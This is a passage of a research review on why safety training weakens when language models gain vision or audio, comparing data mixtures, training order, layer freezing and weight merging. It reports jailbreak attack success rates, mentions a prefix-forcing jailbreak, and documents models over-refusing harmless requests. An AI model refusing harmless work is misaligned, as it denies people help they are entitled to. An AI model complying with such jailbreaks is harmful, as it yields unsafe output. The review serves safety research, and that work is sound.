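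Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, tested over-refusal directly in a small Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.72 billion parameters. Over six separate training runs, they kept the same 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers to benign requests but raised general data from 10% to 60% of the training mix. This reduced the refusals' share of the mix from about 76% to about 34%.

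With up to 30% general data, the model refused all 16 harmful test requests. It refused 15 at 40%, 14 at 50% and 15 at 60%. Over-refusal changed much more, falling from 11 of 34 harmless requests at 10% general data to 2 at 50%, then rising to 4 at 60%. The loss of safety is one or two requests, and each mixture was trained only once. Menezes and colleagues warn that the sample is too small to establish the shape of either curve, though the fall from 11 unwanted refusals to 2 is harder to attribute to chance. On this evidence, cutting refusals from 76% to 42% of the training data mostly removed refusals of harmless requests.

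In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Llama kept an MMLU score of 53.49% after adapter training on safety data alone, with an attack success rate of 0.45% on WildJailbreak. Menezes and colleagues also trained only an adapter, using LoRA, but their Portuguese model still over-refused at high safety shares, so a good score on general tests doesn't rule out over-refusal.

Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, used DPO to train versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. They mixed general preference data into their safety data in proportions of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, and compared the mixtures at equal amounts of total data and at equal amounts of safety data. The second comparison matters more here, because a smaller number of safety examples can't explain its results. Models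 trained on any mixture that contained general data were less safe than those trained on safety data alone, and larger proportions of general data reduced safety more. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues advise developers not to mix in any general data.

That advice seems too strong, because they compared the mixtures only on attack success, and general data would be most likely to help with over-refusal. They tested over-refusal only in models trained on safety data alone, and the results varied widely. The 70-billion-parameter Llama, the safest of their models, refused more than 20% of harmless requests after about 4,000 safety examples, while the other three changed little over the same range. With 50,000 examples, the 8-billion-parameter Llama refused up to 35% of one set of harmless requests and 70% of a harder set. The largest Qwen's over-refusal rate was stable even at 100,000 examples.

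All three studies found that adding general data weakens the effect of a fixed set of safety examples, as share dilution predicts. But apart from Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues' runs with no safety data, the safety share never went below about 17%. The dilution claim is mainly about developers who start with a small share, such as the 10% or less in *Llama 2*, and then add a lot of other data. A fall from 5% to 1% might do more damage than these experiments suggest, or it might do less, because models trained on so few refusals have less over-refusal to lose.

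The mixtures also differed in training length. The largest Portuguese mixture had more than twice as many examples as the smallest, and the model went through each mixture three times. The extra training could have moved the model further from its starting point, regardless of the share of refusals. A fairer comparison would also train the model on the smaller mixture for as many steps as on the larger one, although this would repeat each refusal more often.

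### How many safety examples are enough

The evidence suggests that models need something closer to a fixed number of safety examples than a fixed share of the training data, at least when safety training has its own stage. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues got most of their improvement from the first 2,000 safety examples, except with the smallest Qwen, which kept improving roughly in proportion to the data. After 1,000 examples, the 8-billion-parameter Llama was already safer than the 72-billion-parameter Qwen, and they could find no difference in the published training recipes to explain it. The number of examples that works for one model may therefore be a poor guide for another.

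The study also varied how many harmful topics and jailbreak styles the safety data covered. The number of examples mattered more than their variety, even though the test used only topics and styles missing from the training data. This is mild evidence against thin coverage as an explanation for safety failures in text. It doesn't show that safety training on text examples would carry over to images.

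In *SafeMol*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar number in chemistry. They studied Omni-Mol, a model that takes molecular graphs (structured descriptions of atoms and bonds) as well as text. Before safety training, Omni-Mol tried to answer 50% of the dangerous requests in text and 92% of those with a graph attached. Safety training on about 3,000 examples reduced these figures to 0% and 2%. Most of the reduction came from about 2,000 examples, equal to 0.14% of Omni-Mol's original training corpus.

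The 0.14% figure compares the sizes of two separate stages, so it isn't the share of safety data in a single training mix. During the safety stage, the model wasn't training on the rest of the corpus. The 2,000 examples also included legitimate questions about hazardous molecules and ordinary chemistry tasks, so fewer than 2,000 taught refusal. The backbone stayed frozen, and only the connector and some small added parts were trained. The result does show that a large safety stage isn't always needed after million-example training. However, refusals of ordinary chemistry tasks also rose from zero to about 16% in text and 11% with graphs.

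A large number of safety examples doesn't guarantee safe behavior either. Menezes and colleagues tried DPO three times without success before turning to supervised fine-tuning. One attempt used about 28,400 preference pairs, and the model still complied with harmful requests as readily as before. In another, the model learned to prefer the safe answer in almost every training pair, yet refused none of 16 new harmful requests when it had to write its own replies. Supervised fine-tuning on the 1,539 refusals worked, so the training method can matter more than the number or share of safety examples.

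### Which examples the share contains

The strongest evidence that the share of safety data means little by itself comes from Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*. They fine-tuned three chat models on seven tasks, including school maths, medical questions and translation. They added one safety example for every 100 task examples, or roughly 70 to 100 safety examples per run, and varied where the safety examples came from. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the seven tasks.

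| Model | No safety data | Random examples from Aegis | Random examples from BeaverTails | Selected examples from BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 20.24% | 7.50% | 59.23% | 13.70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.06% | 13.77% | 50.08% | 12.29% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.75% | 37.77% | 88.31% | 62.43% |

Aegis and BeaverTails are public safety datasets. Adding random examples from Aegis to the fine-tuning data made every model safer than fine-tuning without safety data, while adding the same number from BeaverTails made every model less safe. When Zhang and colleagues raised the proportion of BeaverTails data in the maths task, safety got even worse. An experimenter who used only BeaverTails might have concluded that a larger share of safety data is harmful.

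This is probably partly because a safety dataset contains more than refusals. Keeping only refusals of harmful requests, balanced across types of harm, reduced Llama's figure for BeaverTails from 59.23% to 27.89%. That is still worse than using no safety data, so removing the other replies solves only part of the problem.

The selected examples in the last column are those whose safe reply differs most from the model's own reply, as measured in its internal states. In a simpler experiment that supports the same idea, the researchers sorted harmful prompts by whether a model already refused them, paired every prompt with the same one-line refusal, and fine-tuned on each group. In all three models, training on prompts the model had previously answered gave better protection than training on prompts it had refused. The safety share therefore seems better used on prompts the model does not already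 refuse.

Even with Aegis, a larger share of safety data didn't always help. A few examples sharply reduced attack success, but adding more sometimes raised it again, and over-refusal generally increased as safety improved. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models overfit to particular risks because the set of examples was narrow. More important for share dilution, well-chosen safety examples making up about 1% of the data could outweigh the damage from the other 99%. By the gradient formula given earlier, a share that small is enough only if the task data conflict mildly with safety or the safety examples produce much larger gradients.

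Tan and colleagues also got better results with fewer safety examples. Their Llama model trained on 14,000 chosen examples, a share of about 5%, answered 90.2% of the search-app requests safely, against 77.6% with 60,000 examples. General ability didn't suffer. But they trained on the chosen examples with a modified form of DPO, which they found beat ordinary DPO on the same amount of data, so the choice of examples explains only part of the improvement. On a public test set, the model trained on 60,000 examples still did slightly better.

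Tan and colleagues also found that a model can lack the facts it needs to recognise a dangerous request, a problem that training on more refusals may never fix. For example, acetomorphine is another name for heroin, but the word looks a lot like acetaminophen, a common painkiller. A model that can't tell the two apart can't refuse for the right reason, however much safety training it has had. On requests with malicious intent, safety levelled off after about 3,000 training examples of that kind. On requests that depended on knowledge of dangerous facts, safety kept improving with more data but stayed below 90%. In one model, it rose from 72.9% to 90.1% only when the researchers let the model look up information and check its own answers. A low score caused by missing knowledge could easily be mistaken for diluted safety training.

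How safe replies are written also matters in models with vision. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* that training on plain refusals often made such models less helpful. Training on replies that first reasoned about the risk made them about as safe as training on refusals did, and preserved more of their general ability.

The choice of general data also has an effect. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, combining the safety examples with a general dataset called LIMA gave the largest gain in safety and the largest loss of general ability. OpenOrca, another general dataset, gave the smallest of both. LIMA has only about 1,000 examples, so the difference may reflect a higher share of safety data in its mixture rather than some general data diluting safety more than others.

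In the Portuguese model, a small change in the helpful examples reduced wrongful refusals without a large change in the data mix. An earlier version wrongly refused 8 of 34 harmless requests, including some about helping a friend in crisis. Menezes and colleagues increased the helpful examples from 145 to 280, partly by repeating examples about crises, and wrongful refusals fell to 4. The proportion of general data barely changed, from 48.7% to 48.3%.

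### When the model sees them

The Portuguese model also shows why it matters which training stage the share of safety data refers to. After Menezes and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 291,223 instructions, but before any safety training, it refused only about 1–3% of harmful requests. The final safety stage used about 3,500 examples, of which 1,539 were refusals. The model then refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests and wrongly refused 9.2% of 184 harmless ones.

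Those 1,539 refusals make up about 0.5% of the examples in the two stages together, but 44% of the examples in the last stage. Putting them in a separate final stage evidently helped, because 0.5% should have been far too small if safety depended only on the overall share. Measuring how much it helped would require a second model trained on all the same data in one mixture. Still, a developer who adds a large amount of image or conversational data before a separate safety stage may see little dilution, even though the overall share of safety data falls sharply.

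Safety training can also come much earlier. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) placed it between pretraining and post-training. Each model started with 185,000 safety and general prompts and wrote notes on what the user wanted, which facts were relevant and what an answer might lead to. It then wrote out its reasoning and an answer. A separate model filtered out the poor results, and the original model trained on the rest, about 200 million tokens.

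Average attack success fell from 30.4% to 8.4% in the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, from 34.1% to 6.6% in the 4-billion version and from 25.4% to 4.9% in the 8-billion version. Scores for general ability rose in all three. Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on mixtures with different shares of safety data. Models that had skipped the middle stage became less safe as that share shrank, but models that had gone through it stayed largely safe even when the fine-tuning contained no safety examples. They also kept much of their safety after reinforcement learning on general prompts with no safety reward.

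Without the middle stage, the models behaved as share dilution predicts, although the number of safety examples may have fallen along with the share. The safety share in later training hardly mattered for models that had gone through the middle stage. This result also counts against the idea that later training inevitably overwrites earlier safety training. But harmless fine-tuning undid most of the safety training in the Mistral-7B experiment described earlier, so safety training evidently lasts much better in some cases than in others.

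Something other than early timing may explain the difference. The models that went through the middle stage were trained on more safety material in total, and that material explained why a request was dangerous instead of just refusing it. Attack success after fine-tuning was also lower with Zhao and colleagues' method than with two others that introduce safety or alignment material before post-training. Since all three methods start early, the content or amount of the material must account for some of that gap. Isolating the effect of timing would require training two copies of a model on identical safety examples, one copy before the general data and the other after it.

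## Experiments that add vision to an aligned language model

The experiments on text didn't change the kind of input. Adding vision changes the kind of input, the backbone's weights, and the share of safety examples in the training data all at once, so comparing a model before and after can't by itself show which change made it less safe. Researchers have learned more by controlling what the image data contains and when the model sees the safety examples.

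### Early comparisons

Pantazopoulos and colleagues compared three released vision-language models with their language-model backbones. They combined each of 40 questions on prohibited subjects, such as how to spread fake news, with four jailbreak prompts to make 160 adversarial queries. They put the plain and adversarial versions to the models and labelled all 1,800 answers by hand. LLaVA-1.5 gave 27.5% more harmful answers than its backbone, Vicuna 13B, with jailbreak prompts and 6% more without them. With jailbreak prompts, even a blank white image led to more harmful answers. But every query to a vision-language model included an image, so the comparison couldn't separate the effect of the image from the effect of the vision training.

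In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) gave each vision model and its language backbone the same text prompts, without images. They scored the answers by searching for stock refusal phrases. On the unsafe questions in XSTest, attack success was 26.5% for LLaVA-1.5 7B and 9.5% for its backbone, Vicuna 7B. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, it was 19.0% for MiniGPT-v2 and zero for its backbone, LLaMA-2 Chat 7B. Representation shift can't explain losses on prompts without images, so training must have changed how the backbone handles text. LLaVA also answered 91.2% of XSTest's harmless questions, compared with 74.0% for Vicuna, so part of the change was a general loss of caution.

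Zong and colleagues then found that some of the image data were harmful. Llama Guard flagged 247 of LLaVA's roughly 665,000 training examples as unsafe, or about 0.04%. Retraining without them reduced LLaVA's attack success rate on XSTest from 26.5% to 22.5%, and from 31.0% to 21.5% in a version trained with LoRA. A few hundred bad examples therefore did a surprising amount of damage, but removing them left most of the loss of safety in place.

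### Vision training on filtered data

To remove harmful training data, Lee and colleagues checked every question and answer in LLaVA's two training sets with Llama Guard 3 and the pictures with a detector for unsuitable images, and dropped any example that either one flagged. They then trained LLaMA-2 Chat 7B using the LLaVA-1.5 recipe, which has the usual two phases and keeps the image encoder fixed.

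The second phase, a single pass through LLaVA's instruction data, took about 10,000 steps of 64 examples each, and Lee and colleagues tested the model every 400 steps. Attack success on text prompts rose gradually, from 10.4% in the original chat model to 54.4% at the end of training. This gradual rise fits overwriting, since each step changes the weights further, but it also fits share dilution, since a model trained on a mix with no safety data should keep moving towards whatever suits that mix. On prompts with images, attack success reached 96.2%, but there is no baseline for comparison because the original model couldn't take images.

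The text figure mostly measures resistance to jailbreaks because, judging by the averages, nearly nine-tenths of the prompts appear to come from WildJailbreak. Attack success rose from 10.9% to 58.1% on WildJailbreak, but only from 6.5% to 26.2% on SorryBench, which contains more direct requests.

The table gives the main results and those from a repeat with Vicuna 7B as the backbone. The over-refusal figures come from XSTest, and visual accuracy is an average over three multiple-choice tests. A dash means there is no figure.

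| Backbone | Training | Attack success, text | Attack success, images | Over-refusal | Visual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 | None (original model) | 10.4% | – | 68.0% | – |
| LLaMA-2 | Vision only | 54.4% | 96.2% | 19.6% | 64.3% |
| LLaMA-2 | Vision and safety data mixed | 44.8% | 3.1% | 21.2% | 64.1% |
| LLaMA-2 | Vision, then safety data | 0.7% | 0.7% | 73.2% | 42.3% |
| LLaMA-2 | Merged model | 0.3% | 0.7% | – | 61.6% |
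| Vicuna | None (original model) | 11.6% | – | 27.3% | – |
| Vicuna | Vision only | 58.7% | 97.3% | 25.3% | 61.1% |
| Vicuna | Vision and safety data mixed | 51.1% | 8.0% | 27.8% | 60.9% |
| Vicuna | Vision, then safety data | 1.0% | 1.1% | 92.8% | 39.9% |
| Vicuna | Merged model | 0.8% | 1.1% | 31.1% | 49.4% |

LLaMA-2's over-refusal fell from 68.0% to 19.6% during vision training, so some of its apparent loss of safety could be a loss of excess caution. This is a poor explanation for the whole loss, because Vicuna's over-refusal hardly changed while the success rate of text attacks on it rose about fivefold. LLaMA-2 also didn't become worse at everything, since its average score on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths and languages was 51.4% both before and after vision training.

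### The same safety data, mixed in or added afterwards

Lee and colleagues tried to restore safety with VLGuard, a dataset that Zong and colleagues built for this purpose. It has 977 harmful images, each with one instruction and an answer explaining the harm, and 1,023 harmless images, each with one safe and one unsafe instruction. Of the roughly 3,000 examples, 2,000 teach the model to refuse or object. Zong and colleagues put the dataset at 0.3% of LLaVA's instruction data, so with a batch size of 64, only about one batch in five contains a refusal.

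Adding this small amount to the image data cut the success rate of image-prompt attacks on LLaMA-2 from 96.2% to 3.1%, with almost no loss of visual accuracy. The rate for text prompts fell only from 54.4% to 44.8%. This fits thin coverage better than a low share of safety data as the main problem, since every safety example included an image and the model remained vulnerable to text prompts. A low share should have left both kinds of prompt unsafe.

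Attack success was 0.4% and 0.0% on two of the three image tests, but 39.5% on the third, SIUO, in which the text and the image are each harmless and only the combination is unsafe. VLGuard doesn't cover such cases, because its unsafe examples always have a harmful image or a harmful instruction. Leaving a subject out of the training data seems to matter less. When Zong and colleagues trained LLaVA on VLGuard without its privacy examples, attack success on unsafe images about privacy still fell to zero.

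Zong and colleagues mixed VLGuard safety data into LLaVA 7B's training, which protected the model against unsafe text as well as unsafe images. Its attack success rate on XSTest's unsafe questions was 4.0%, compared with 9.5% for Vicuna. When each AdvBench request ended with an order to begin the answer "Absolutely, here's", the rate was 10.6%, compared with 78.3% for the ordinary LLaVA. Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same backbone (Vicuna), recipe and safety data, but 51.1% of text attacks still succeeded.

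The results probably differ because WildJailbreak's requests are more thoroughly disguised than AdvBench's, though the judges differed too. On the direct requests in SorryBench, Lee and colleagues' LLaMA-2 mixture did reduce attack success, from 26.2% to 15.8%. A few thousand image-based safety examples may therefore restore many refusals of direct text requests but do little against text jailbreaks.

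Training on VLGuard after the image data, instead of alongside it, reduced attack success to 0.7% on both text and image prompts. It also made LLaMA-2 refuse most harmless questions again, as the original model had. This side effect is clearer in Vicuna, because the original Vicuna refused fewer harmless questions. Its over-refusal rate rose from 27.3% before any vision training to 92.8%.

LLaMA-2's average visual accuracy also fell from 64.3% to 42.3%, but almost all of the drop came from one test, MME, where the score fell from 61.2% to 2.0%. Scores on the other two tests fell by about 5 and 3 points. MME's questions have two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. A score of 2% suggests that the model refused or replied in a form the scoring didn't accept, not that it had lost the ability to interpret images.

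Later work found that training on VLGuard can make models refuse requests simply because they include an image. In *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (2025), a model trained on VLGuard refused nearly half of a set of harmless instructions when they came with a blank white image, and far fewer when they came as text alone. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* cites a larger effect in a recent model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, whose refusals of harmless image requests rose from 21.0% to 95.0%. When a model refuses this many harmless requests, a low attack success rate on images is weak evidence that it is safe. Lee and colleagues measured over-refusal only on text, but their mixed model's normal visual accuracy suggests that it wasn't refusing images indiscriminately.

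Mixing ordinary examples into the final training stage can prevent much of the over-refusal. Zong and colleagues' LLaVA answered only 41.6% of XSTest's harmless questions after training on VLGuard alone, but 80.8% after training on VLGuard plus 5,000 examples from LLaVA's original data. Attack success on VLGuard's unsafe images stayed below 1%. Adding 5,000 text-only examples from another dataset worked about as well. This approach was less successful in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025), where InternVL2-8B became overcautious and noticeably less helpful even with 5,000 LLaVA examples added.

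### Preference training, freezing and merging

For preference training, Lee and colleagues switched to Tulu-2 7B, which has the same architecture as LLaMA-2 but had only been through supervised fine-tuning. After vision training, its attack success rate was 64.7% on text and 95.4% on images. DPO on text-only safety preferences reduced these rates to 40.9% and 90.8%. DPO on preferences that included images reduced them to 19.5% and 14.0%, but over-refusal rose from 14.4% to 42.0%. There are no scores for Tulu-2 before vision training, so these runs show how much safety DPO added but not how much vision training had removed.

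To test where the damage occurred, Lee and colleagues froze layers 6 to 14 of LLaMA-2's 32 during vision training. Earlier research had identified these layers as important for recognising and refusing harmful requests. Text attacks succeeded 41.3% of the time, compared with 58.6% when every layer was trained, and visual accuracy was slightly better. Image attacks still succeeded 91.5% of the time. Freezing layers 0 to 5 or layers 15 to 31 gave no protection, even though layers 15 to 31 make up more than half the network.

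Freezing nine layers prevented about a third of the rise in text attack success without adding any safety examples. This is good evidence that overwriting partly causes the rise. The comparison is slightly uncertain because the fully trained model scored 58.6% in this experiment but 54.4% in the main results, for what appears to be the same training. The 17-point difference from freezing nine layers is much larger than that discrepancy, but the small differences between the other freezing runs may be noise.

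The number of parameters that training can change seems to be a poor guide to how much safety a model loses. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) states that models lose more safety when a larger portion of them is fine-tuned. But in Zong and colleagues' experiments, LoRA changed far fewer parameters than full training and still produced less safe models. After they removed the harmful examples, the two methods gave similar results. Zong and colleagues suggest that LoRA learns more readily from small amounts of data, including harmful data.

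Lee and colleagues' most successful method was to average the weights of two models:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=0.4\,\theta_{\text{safe}}+0.6\,\theta_{\text{vision}}$$

The safe model was trained on VLGuard after the image data. The vision model had extra training on conversations about images. With LLaMA-2, the merged model was as safe as the safe model and recovered most of the lost visual accuracy. With Vicuna, merging kept attack success at about 1% and cut over-refusal from 92.8% to 31.1%, but visual accuracy was still well below that of the model with vision training only. Lee and colleagues chose the value of 0.4 because it gave the best combined score, which may make the result look slightly better than it should.

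The merged model has no more parameters than either of the models averaged to make it. If a network of that size lacked room for both vision and safety, no average of the two models should have done so well. At least with LLaMA-2, some weights suit both objectives, and ordinary mixed training failed to find them.

### Share, coverage or overwriting

The loss of safety after filtered vision training could come from either share dilution or overwriting. Thin coverage and representation shift can't be the whole explanation, because the training also damaged text refusals. For prompts with images, representation shift remains a strong candidate. *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that correcting internal states without further training recovered much of the backbone's safety.

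The effect of training order is consistent with share dilution, but there are other possible explanations. Text attacks succeeded 44.8% of the time when VLGuard examples made up 0.3% of a training mixture, and 0.7% of the time when the same examples had a final stage to themselves. A 0.3% share may have been too small, but the mixture also lacked LLaMA-2's original safety data. The model had trained on that data earlier, so the image data could overwrite what it had learned whether or not VLGuard was in the mixture. The final stage also made the model refuse many requests indiscriminately, which lowers attack success without teaching it to recognise harm.

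A fairer test would run the single-mixture experiment described earlier with several different shares of safety data. Zong and colleagues varied the amount of VLGuard data from 100 to 2,000 samples. A small number was enough against plain harmful requests, while larger numbers gave more protection against requests that also ordered the model to comply. But they used a separate safety stage with a fixed amount of ordinary data, so the number of safety examples and their share rose together.

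Lee and colleagues also did not run a text-only control of equal length. Goel (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, notes that language models can lose safety when fine-tuned on harmless text. The Mistral-7B experiment described earlier also showed a larger rise in attack success than LLaMA-2 did. LLaVA's instruction data include ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, so part of the vision training is ordinary chat. A text-only control would have been practical, since each vision run took about six hours on four graphics processors.

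### Frozen backbones

A model with an entirely frozen backbone keeps its text refusals. *PolyJailbreak* (2025) contrasts this design with LLaVA, whose trained backbone made it much easier to attack than Vicuna with the same text.

Images can still get past a frozen model's refusals. *Implicit Multimodal Alignment* (2024) found that frozen language models of up to 7 billion parameters can work with images, even though images and text produce very different internal representations. A frozen model may therefore process a harmful picture well enough to answer, without producing the internal states that lead to refusal. Lee and colleagues' partial freezing similarly gave some protection for text and very little for images.

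*How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) comes close to providing the missing comparison. It kept the image encoder and language model frozen and trained only a simple connector, on the same data as LLaVA-1.5. The experiment was designed to study internal representations, not refusals. Safety tests on such a model, and on one with a trainable language model, would show how much of the loss of safety on image prompts depends on changes to the language model's weights.

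Commercial developers have used designs that keep vision more separate from the backbone. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), from Meta, describes adding a cross-attention layer after every fourth self-attention layer of the original network, so that the language model can draw on the image. In the largest version, the new layers have about 100 billion parameters. A developer could train them without changing the original layers. But the released Llama 3.2 Vision model can't show how that alone would affect safety, because, according to *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Meta gave it further fine-tuning and RLHF, with synthetic examples meant to protect it against attacks through images.

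### Evidence from newer models

LLaMA-2 and Vicuna date from 2023, and no one seems to have repeated Lee and colleagues' experiment in a controlled way on a backbone from 2025 or 2026. Recent studies mostly compare a finished vision-language model's refusals with and without an image. This comparison shows whether images weaken refusals, but not how vision training changed the backbone.

Newer models don't all follow the LLaVA pattern. *MMAligner* found that LLaVA and its successor LLaVA-NeXT refused fewer than 5% of unsafe requests that included an image. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) tested ten vision-language models and found that refusals depended mainly on the text. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 90.7% of direct harmful requests in text alone and 76.9% when a harmful image came with them. In about half the cases where the image turned a refusal into compliance, the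 model mentioned the image before it complied. For Qwen3-VL-2B, adding an image, even a blank one, instead raised the refusal rate on harmful requests from 85.6% to between 88% and 99%.

Qwen3-VL-2B also refused 42% of safe requests that came with a harmful image, so it may have learned to treat images as a warning sign, much like the models trained on VLGuard. Both Qwen models still refused most harmful text, so a model can have strong text refusals after gaining vision. The finished models don't show whether vision training left those refusals alone or later safety training restored them. According to *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026), dedicated safety training for images is still uncommon because unsafe multimodal examples are much harder to collect than unsafe text.

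Extra training without safety data can make a vision-language model safer. *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) trained models to follow an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of whose instructions take priority when they conflict. The training data contained no safety examples, yet the models became substantially better at resisting image-based jailbreaks. The gains were largest when the training data included images, and against attacks in which the model had to infer an instruction from the picture rather than read it. Lee and colleagues' vision training also contained no safety data, but it made the model less safe. The instruction-hierarchy data taught models to decide which instructions to follow, a skill that also helps them refuse.

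## Experiments with audio, and whether safety training carries over between modalities

Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, fine-tuned audio models on harmless questions, either as recorded speech or as written transcripts. The transcripts provide the text-only control that Lee and colleagues' vision experiments lacked. The models could already handle speech, so the study shows how further training affects safety, not what happens when a model first gains audio.

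### The same questions as speech and as text

Audio language models usually have the same parts as LLaVA, but with an encoder for sound instead of images. Roh and colleagues kept the encoder fixed and trained only a LoRA adapter in the backbone, so any change in safety had to come from the backbone. Their main dataset had 6,083 spoken questions on subjects such as history and science. They ranked the questions by similarity in meaning to harmful requests, then trained on the closest 25%, 50% or 75%. The questions were harmless, and no run included safety examples.

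The models were tested on 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, read out by a speech synthesiser. The table gives attack success rates after training on the closest 25% of the questions.

| Model | Before | After training on speech | After training on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.69% | 20.19% | 2.12% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19% | 9.42% | 16.35% |

Speech made Audio Flamingo 3 less safe and text made it safer. Speech and text both made Qwen2.5-Omni less safe, but text had the larger effect, as it did in most of the other Qwen runs.

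Share dilution can't explain why speech conflicts with safety more in one model and text in the other. The safety share was zero in every run, and within each model the speech and text versions had the same questions, adapter settings and number of training steps. If only the share mattered, speech and text would do equal damage, and neither would make a model safer.

The choice of questions mattered even more than their form. A third model, Kimi-Audio, started with an attack success rate of 4.62%. The rate was 5.38% after training on a random quarter of the spoken questions, 87.12% after training on the quarter closest in meaning to harmful requests, and 3.27% after training on the quarter farthest from them. Training on the closest three quarters used three times as much non-safety data as training on the closest quarter, yet the rate was only 16.92%. The results are noisy, since a random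 half of the data gave 2.88% and a random three quarters gave 32.69%. Small differences between runs may therefore mean little, but noise of that size wouldn't explain the gap between the closest and farthest quarters.

### The explanation by encoder design

Roh and colleagues attribute the reversal to how each model turns sound into input for its backbone. Audio Flamingo 3 passes the encoder's output through a small network that, they argue, compresses it into a narrow region far from where the model represents text. Because the backbone learned to refuse from text, its refusals of spoken requests were fragile from the start. Training on speech weakens those refusals, while training on text does not. Qwen2.5-Omni does not compress the encoder's output this way, so its representations of speech and text overlap. Both kinds of training therefore disturb the same refusals, and text disturbs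 them more because the model learned to refuse from text.

Both models have Qwen2.5-7B as their backbone, so their audio components could plausibly explain the difference between them, but this explanation fits Audio Flamingo 3 better than Qwen2.5-Omni. Roh and colleagues measured the strength of the refusal signal in a late layer of each backbone. In Audio Flamingo 3, it fell from about 186 to 34 after training on speech and stayed near its original level after training on text, as the explanation predicts. In Qwen2.5-Omni, it fell from about 310 to 37 after training on speech and to 42 after training on text, even though text caused the larger rise in attack success. The Qwen measurement is also uncertain, because it compares requests the original model refused with requests it answered, and the model answered only one.

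The explanation also doesn't account for why text made Audio Flamingo 3 safer than before. The learning rate was five times as high for Qwen2.5-Omni, so the encoder wasn't the only difference between the two sets of runs. Attaching two different connectors to the same backbone would be a cleaner test.

Fine-tuning hadn't erased the models' ability to refuse. Roh and colleagues took a badly damaged version of each model and added a short written instruction to refuse harmful requests. Attack success on AdvBench fell to zero in two models and to 0.58% in the third. Wang, Guan and colleagues similarly concluded that image training obscures safety training without removing it.

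### How well refusals carry over to speech

A model may refuse spoken requests even if it never had safety training on speech. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, found that refusal in five audio models depended much more on the inherited text model than on the tested parts that connect it to sound. If safety training on text partly carries over to speech, having few spoken safety examples should do less damage than their share of the safety data would suggest.

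In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models the same harmful requests as text and as speech, and the models refused about as often in both forms. They did much worse when the words were harmless and only the sound revealed a risk, as when a child's voice asks how to replace a ceiling light bulb. The leading models could usually tell that the speaker was a child when asked directly, and they answered suitably when the prompt stated it in writing. But they often failed to act on the voice alone, even with a reminder that the speaker and background might matter. These models seem to have learned how to respond to the risk but not to apply that knowledge when only the sound reveals it, as we would expect if safety training covered such cases thinly.

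Other comparisons of speech and text give mixed results. In *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025), most models were less safe with spoken instructions, but the largest figures need careful interpretation. When SALMONN-7B received instructions as speech instead of text, its rate of non-refusal rose by 67.14%, but its rate of unsafe answers rose by only 4.47%. In *SEA* (2025), Lu, Peng and colleagues had to discard this model's results on fully spoken requests because it only repeated what it heard, which is neither a refusal nor harmful compliance.

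Whether a model responds less safely to speech or to text also depends on the model. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) reports that Phi-4 gave more toxic answers to audio and Qwen2 gave more toxic answers to text, though both differences were small. Lu and colleagues found that Qwen2-Audio gave unsafe answers to 14.66% of written requests and 7.70% of spoken ones. For the older Qwen-Audio, the rates were 12.20% for written requests and 47.24% for spoken ones.

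Few of these results include a good measure of over-refusal. *AOR-Bench* (2026) presents itself as the first test set designed for over-refusal in audio models, and says earlier work relied on text tests converted to audio. A model that looks equally safe in speech and text may refuse harmless requests more often in one of them.

### Safety data that match the input

Pan, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested thin coverage more directly in *Omni-SafetyBench*. They made 24 versions of each of 972 harmful requests, using text, images, video, audio and combinations of these, and tested 11 models that accept all four types of input. They counted only cases where the model's answer to a separate question showed that it had understood the input.

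Most models were less safe when a request combined several modalities. The open model VITA-1.5, for example, gave harmful answers to 5.06% of single-modality requests and about 37% of requests that combined two or more. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose only from 7.25% for single-modality requests to 11.28% for those that combined sound, pictures and text, so a steep decline in safety isn't inevitable.

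Pan and colleagues then gave one of the weaker models, MiniCPM-o 2.6, further safety training on four existing datasets, two of text and two of images with text. The table gives attack success rates before and after.

| Safety data | Text | Image and text | Audio and text | Image, audio and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 15.62% | 62.32% | 49.75% | 61.30% |
| HH-Harmless (text) | 5.72% | 40.48% | 26.82% | 40.14% |
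| PKU-SafeRLHF (text) | 7.79% | 50.44% | 36.49% | 51.79% |
| VLGuard (image and text) | 5.62% | 13.56% | 16.87% | 25.20% |
| SPA-VL (image and text) | 5.74% | 15.59% | 16.94% | 20.12% |

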